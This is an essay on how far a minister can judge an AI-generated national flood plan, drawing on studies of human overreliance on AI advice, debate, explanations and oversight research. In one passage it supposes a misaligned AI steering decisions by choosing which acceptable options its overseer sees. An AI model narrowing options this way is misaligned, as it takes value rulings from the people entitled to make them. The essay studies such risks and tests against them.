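The minister can't check the flood risk in this way, and her staff would have to build a model to try. People in the earlier experiments mostly went along with the AI when they knew nothing that contradicted it. So an explanation of the flood model would probably make her more willing to accept its result, whether or not it was right.

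Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this pattern with newer models and with judgments closer to hers. Their 416 raters answered questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying, and the researchers took the most common answer among three raters. On questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for raters who saw the model's three best answers, each with a short rationale. On questions the model got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the rationales. Raters recognised detailed unsafe plans 89.7% of the time without help and 81.2% with it, but they judged safe plans more accurately with help.

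Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't establish that the assistance caused the differences. But general persuasion would produce the observed shift towards approving both safe and unsafe plans.

The minister may also see more support for the flood estimate than there is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe this danger in safety research done by AI systems, where many results can share a method or an assumption. A reader who treats those results as independent will be too confident, even if each one is correct within its stated uncertainty. Similarly, the AI might cite ten flood studies that all use one rainfall model, and a mistake in that model would affect all ten.

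The finding most relevant to the tradeoff between the cities and the villages is that advice had a large effect on people's judgments in the footbridge dilemma, with or without an argument. This is weak evidence about a minister, who has a mandate, a record of earlier decisions and probably a view of her own. But it shows that a person's ruling can depend heavily on which side an adviser takes, even when the adviser supplies no new facts.

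That finding complicates the claim that people are right by definition about their own preferences. A person's answer also depends on what she knows and how she is asked. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) therefore considers a more demanding standard, the answer she would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and someone to point out her biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. By this standard, she can be wrong about her own values, and a good explanation could bring her closer to the right answer. The minister is also ruling for a whole country, and she cannot tell from her own preferences what the villagers want.

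The three kinds of claim also overlap. To compare floods in different decades, the AI needs a discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than the same loss today. At 3% a year, damage of €100 million in 50 years counts as €23 million now. At 1%, it counts as €61 million. Choosing the rate is a value judgment, though it may look technical, because the rate determines how much the country should give up for people who are not yet born. Measuring damage in money is also a value judgment, because it makes a street of expensive houses count for more than a street of cheap ones. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that people can't cleanly separate values from facts when building AI models. If the AI decides which claims are technical, it may make some value rulings before the minister sees the plan.

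### Why a real proposal is harder to judge

Feedback on outcomes might teach people when to distrust an AI, but the minister would get it slowly or never. If she refuses the sea walls and the AI is right that the yearly flood risk is 1 in 50, the cities still have a 67% chance of staying dry for 20 years. If the real risk is only 1 in 200, the chance is 90%. She would therefore learn little from two dry decades about which figure was right, and no later event could show whether she should have put the cities before the villages.

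Bowkis and colleagues argue that science usually recovers from errors of judgment because later experiments expose them. They worry that research on the safety of advanced AI can't rely on this, since a single overconfident assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone finds the mistake. A flood plan has a milder version of this problem. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about AI safety research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. People might be able to check the flood model's code this way, but not its forecast for the coming decades.

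Checking also takes time, and a national flood plan might come with thousands of pages of analysis. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before the content becomes too hard for experts to understand. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), keeping a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop". A minister who reads only the AI's own explanation does not have that independent view.

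The AI may also know far more than the person ruling on its proposal, and writers disagree about how much this matters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate between AI systems could let a capable judge follow arguments she couldn't have thought of, but could amplify a weaker judge's biases. It proposes there may be a threshold of ability between the two outcomes, and says nobody knows whether people are above it.

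*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is more pessimistic. It argues that a useful explanation must be simpler than the full model yet keep everything relevant to the decision, and that some decisions of a superintelligent AI will never be explainable. But the minister only needs to know who gains, who loses and how certain the forecasts are. A simplified account is good enough unless it omits something that would have changed her ruling, and she can't tell from the account whether it does.

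Training may make such omissions harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems on human approval, the remaining mistakes tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Shi and colleagues suggest that people may need evidence, tests or smaller tasks they can verify when judging answers they couldn't have produced. They don't claim that their results show how people will cope with superhuman systems.

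Another difficulty is that the AI chooses which options people see. The experiments hardly tested this, because the researchers usually chose the options. *Unexploitable search*, an AI safety proposal, starts from the fact that many tasks have a large number of acceptable solutions. A misaligned AI could repeatedly pick the ones that suit its own aims without ever giving an unacceptable answer.

Suppose that 50 flood plans would fit the budget and save at least 15 lives a year. If the AI shows the minister three that differ only in when they withdraw protection from the same 40 villages, she will choose the date, but the AI will already have decided that the villages lose protection. This could happen without any bad intent, for example because the AI searched for the cheapest plans and those villages are expensive to defend. Even with a perfectly honest explanation of the three plans, she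 would not know that at least one of the other 47 spares the villages.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Most participants in the experiments spent minutes on a task with a few cents or dollars at stake. A minister has weeks, a staff, political opponents who will look for flaws, and villagers who will object. These are good reasons to expect her to catch more mistakes than an online worker. But the evidence suggests that expertise and time may not be enough. Trained professionals often accepted wrong advice too, and Shi and colleagues found that spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate.

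Practice might help more. In a later round of the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, workers without help were right on 82.7% of sentences, up from 75.1%. By then, showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A ministry that judges many AI proposals might therefore get better at it and need different help as it improves.

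Many of the experiments also used models that are now outdated. This matters less for the finding that people copy an AI's mistakes, since Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026.

A more basic objection is that agreeing with a good reason is not an error. If the AI points out that the villages have only one road out, the minister may be right to change her mind. So even if the AI's advice had a large effect on how people ruled on a real policy, that would not show that they had ruled badly.

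Another objection, based on the accuracy formula, is that a person's contribution may soon not be worth having. Suppose the minister's staff review claims that are either true or false, and accept 90% of the AI's correct claims and 50% of its wrong ones.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy after staff review | AI mistakes corrected, per 1,000 claims | Right claims rejected, per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
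| 70% | 78% | 150 | 70 |
| 90% | 86% | 50 | 90 |
| 99% | 89.6% | 5 | 99 |

The staff's discernment is 40 points in every row. As the AI improves, they become more accurate because they accept most of what it claims, but they have fewer mistakes to correct. Once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time, they would be more accurate if they accepted everything it claims. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that if AI alone consistently beats people working with AI, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions.

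In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AI alone was right on 65.3% of questions and unaided people on 62.5%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 ways of setting up an automatic choice between the two. On average, even the best rule for each set-up scored 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

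Jain and colleagues had more success. They had people use the AI's evidence to judge the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and accepted the AI's answers on the other 1,638. Accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But they could choose the confidence cut-off only because they knew the right answers.

The formula doesn't apply to the tradeoff between the cities and the villages, because it depends on how often the AI is right, and whether an answer to this question is right depends on a judgment about what matters. The argument for deferring to a very accurate AI on the flood risk therefore gives the minister no reason to defer to it on the villages. It also doesn't show that her own ruling is good.

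If the right ruling is the one the minister would reach after unlimited reflection, in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, an AI's prediction of it might be more accurate than the ruling she would make now. That would revive the argument for deferring to the AI. Jain and colleagues accept that AI systems might become good at predicting what people want, but doubt that they could do so in completely new situations without asking anyone. Nobody could measure the accuracy of the AI's prediction either, because nobody can observe the minister after unlimited reflection.

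*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* gives a reason, independent of accuracy, for having a minister decide. Tradeoffs between people's interests need democratic legitimacy, which no technical system can supply, however capable. If that is why she decides, it matters a great deal whether the decision is really hers. The paper also warns that AI's framing of the choice must not manipulate the people who make it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, raises the same problem for people who check AI output. Someone "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of involving a human.

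### What might help the minister

Researchers have tested several ways to protect people's judgment on factual questions, but we mostly have to infer how well these would work for value rulings.

Giving decision-makers sources instead of AI-written prose has the firmest support, but only for checkable facts. The minister's staff should get the address register and past flood records before they see the AI's summary of them. The minister can't look up how many expected deaths in a city would justify flooding a village.

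**Ruling before seeing the AI's recommendation** has moderate support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this kind of independent judgment among the known safeguards for human oversight, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing it. In one of the meal experiments, designs that made people stop and think, such as answering first, reduced overreliance. But the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study also recorded a first impression, and they still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

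Before reading the plan, the minister could write down how much protection she would give up in the villages for each life saved in the cities, and whether compensation would change her answer. This might not stop the AI from influencing her, but it would make any change in her answer visible, and she could then explain it. But she can't rule in advance on a tradeoff she hasn't thought of, and her first answer may be worse than an informed one.

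**Separating facts from tradeoffs** has some indirect support. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested two kinds of help on 122 questions an AI was unsure about. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but brought no significant gain when it was wrong. Other people answered separate parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, and their results did not show this uneven pattern. But when the AI was right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw its top two answers, and so about 8 points lower than people with no help.

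Shi and colleagues tried a similar division of work with Gemini, but the AI had usually filled in the parts already, including 96% of them on questions about different cultures. Across all tasks, when Gemini was wrong, people answered 21.8% of questions correctly with this help and 36.2% without it. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare strictly, but together they suggest that dividing up a decision protects a person's judgment only if her part is still blank when she reaches it.

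For the flood plan, the AI could supply the forecasts and leave the minister to set the discount rate, the weight on equal protection and the compensation for villagers. It would then show which plans fit her answers. Someone other than the AI, perhaps an independent analyst or a second AI, should also look for value choices among the technical settings. Nobody seems to have tested such a procedure on value rulings.

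**Arguments for rival options** have mixed support on factual questions. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people who read AI arguments for opposite verdicts did no worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, but no better when it was right. People can also miss the right answer when it is listed. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AI listed three answers. When its first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about whether a model was lying.

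For value rulings, arguments on both sides may be more useful than these results suggest. Their main drawback in the experiments was that people made less use of the AI's right answers, which doesn't apply to a tradeoff with no right answer. The benefit, a weaker pull towards one side, would remain. But this is only an argument by analogy, because the debate experiments described above all used questions with right answers. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei called for experiments on whether debate works on moral questions when the judge is biased. The rival plans should also come from more than one source, because an AI that writes both sides still decides which options the minister sees.

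When people disagree about values, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends that an AI choose an action that is reasonable either way, or hand the question back for more deliberation. It describes delay as a fairly safe fallback. But delaying the flood plan leaves the cities exposed while the minister thinks. She could still begin with the reversible parts, such as surveys and temporary barriers, and keep maintaining the embankments until she has ruled on them.

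### Tests that need no right answer

Researchers could test these ideas without deciding which ruling is correct. For example, they could give all the officials the same forecasts, randomly assign each one an AI that argues for or against the plan, and check whether the two groups rule differently.

The debate experiment by Liu and colleagues is a useful model. They changed the style of the side accusing the real culprit in some debates and of the side accusing an innocent person in others, which let them separate the effect of a side's style from whether it was right. They rewrote speeches using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated early impressions, and kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary differences in style may matter less.

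A flip in the officials' rulings wouldn't by itself show whether they had learned something or merely followed the AI. The researchers could give each group the other argument later and see whether the gap between the groups closed. If it remained, the rulings depended on which argument the officials read first.

Another approach is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the judgment changes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers about 5,000 résumés and found that a white-sounding or Black-sounding name changed the chance of a reply. People can agree that the name shouldn't matter without knowing whom the employer should hire. Similarly, a researcher could swap the names of the two regions in the flood plan, or describe the same forecast as lives saved or as deaths.

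*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this method to AI systems whose answers people can't score. In one case, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his record. The same check could work on human rulings. If officials became more likely to approve the flood plan after researchers made it worse for the villages and changed nothing else, their way of deciding would be flawed. But an official who approved everything would pass every such check, so consistency alone doesn't show good judgment.

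Researchers could expose that official by planting flaws in the flood plan, such as a wrong number of homes, an undisclosed discount rate or no mention that the plan cuts off a village's only road. They would also need to give reviewers versions without flaws, to count false alarms. Of the flaws in Park and colleagues' study, participants noticed missing steps least often, so reviewers may be worst at spotting an omitted tradeoff. Ministries could run such checks during ordinary work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the AI, and requiring people to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

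Reviewers who catch planted flaws might still miss an AI's own mistakes. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, whereas Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. They imagine an AI that writes a test for deceptive behaviour but gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of such mistakes than of planted ones.

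Finally, researchers could compare the minister's procedure with a slower one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests identifying good judges partly by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had more time to think. Some officials could spend a month studying the flood plan with independent hydrologists and representatives of the villages, while others ruled after reading the AI's explanation. Officials in both groups would disagree among themselves, as people do about values. But if one group approved the plan far more often, the researchers could ask what the slower group had learned that the AI's explanation left out.
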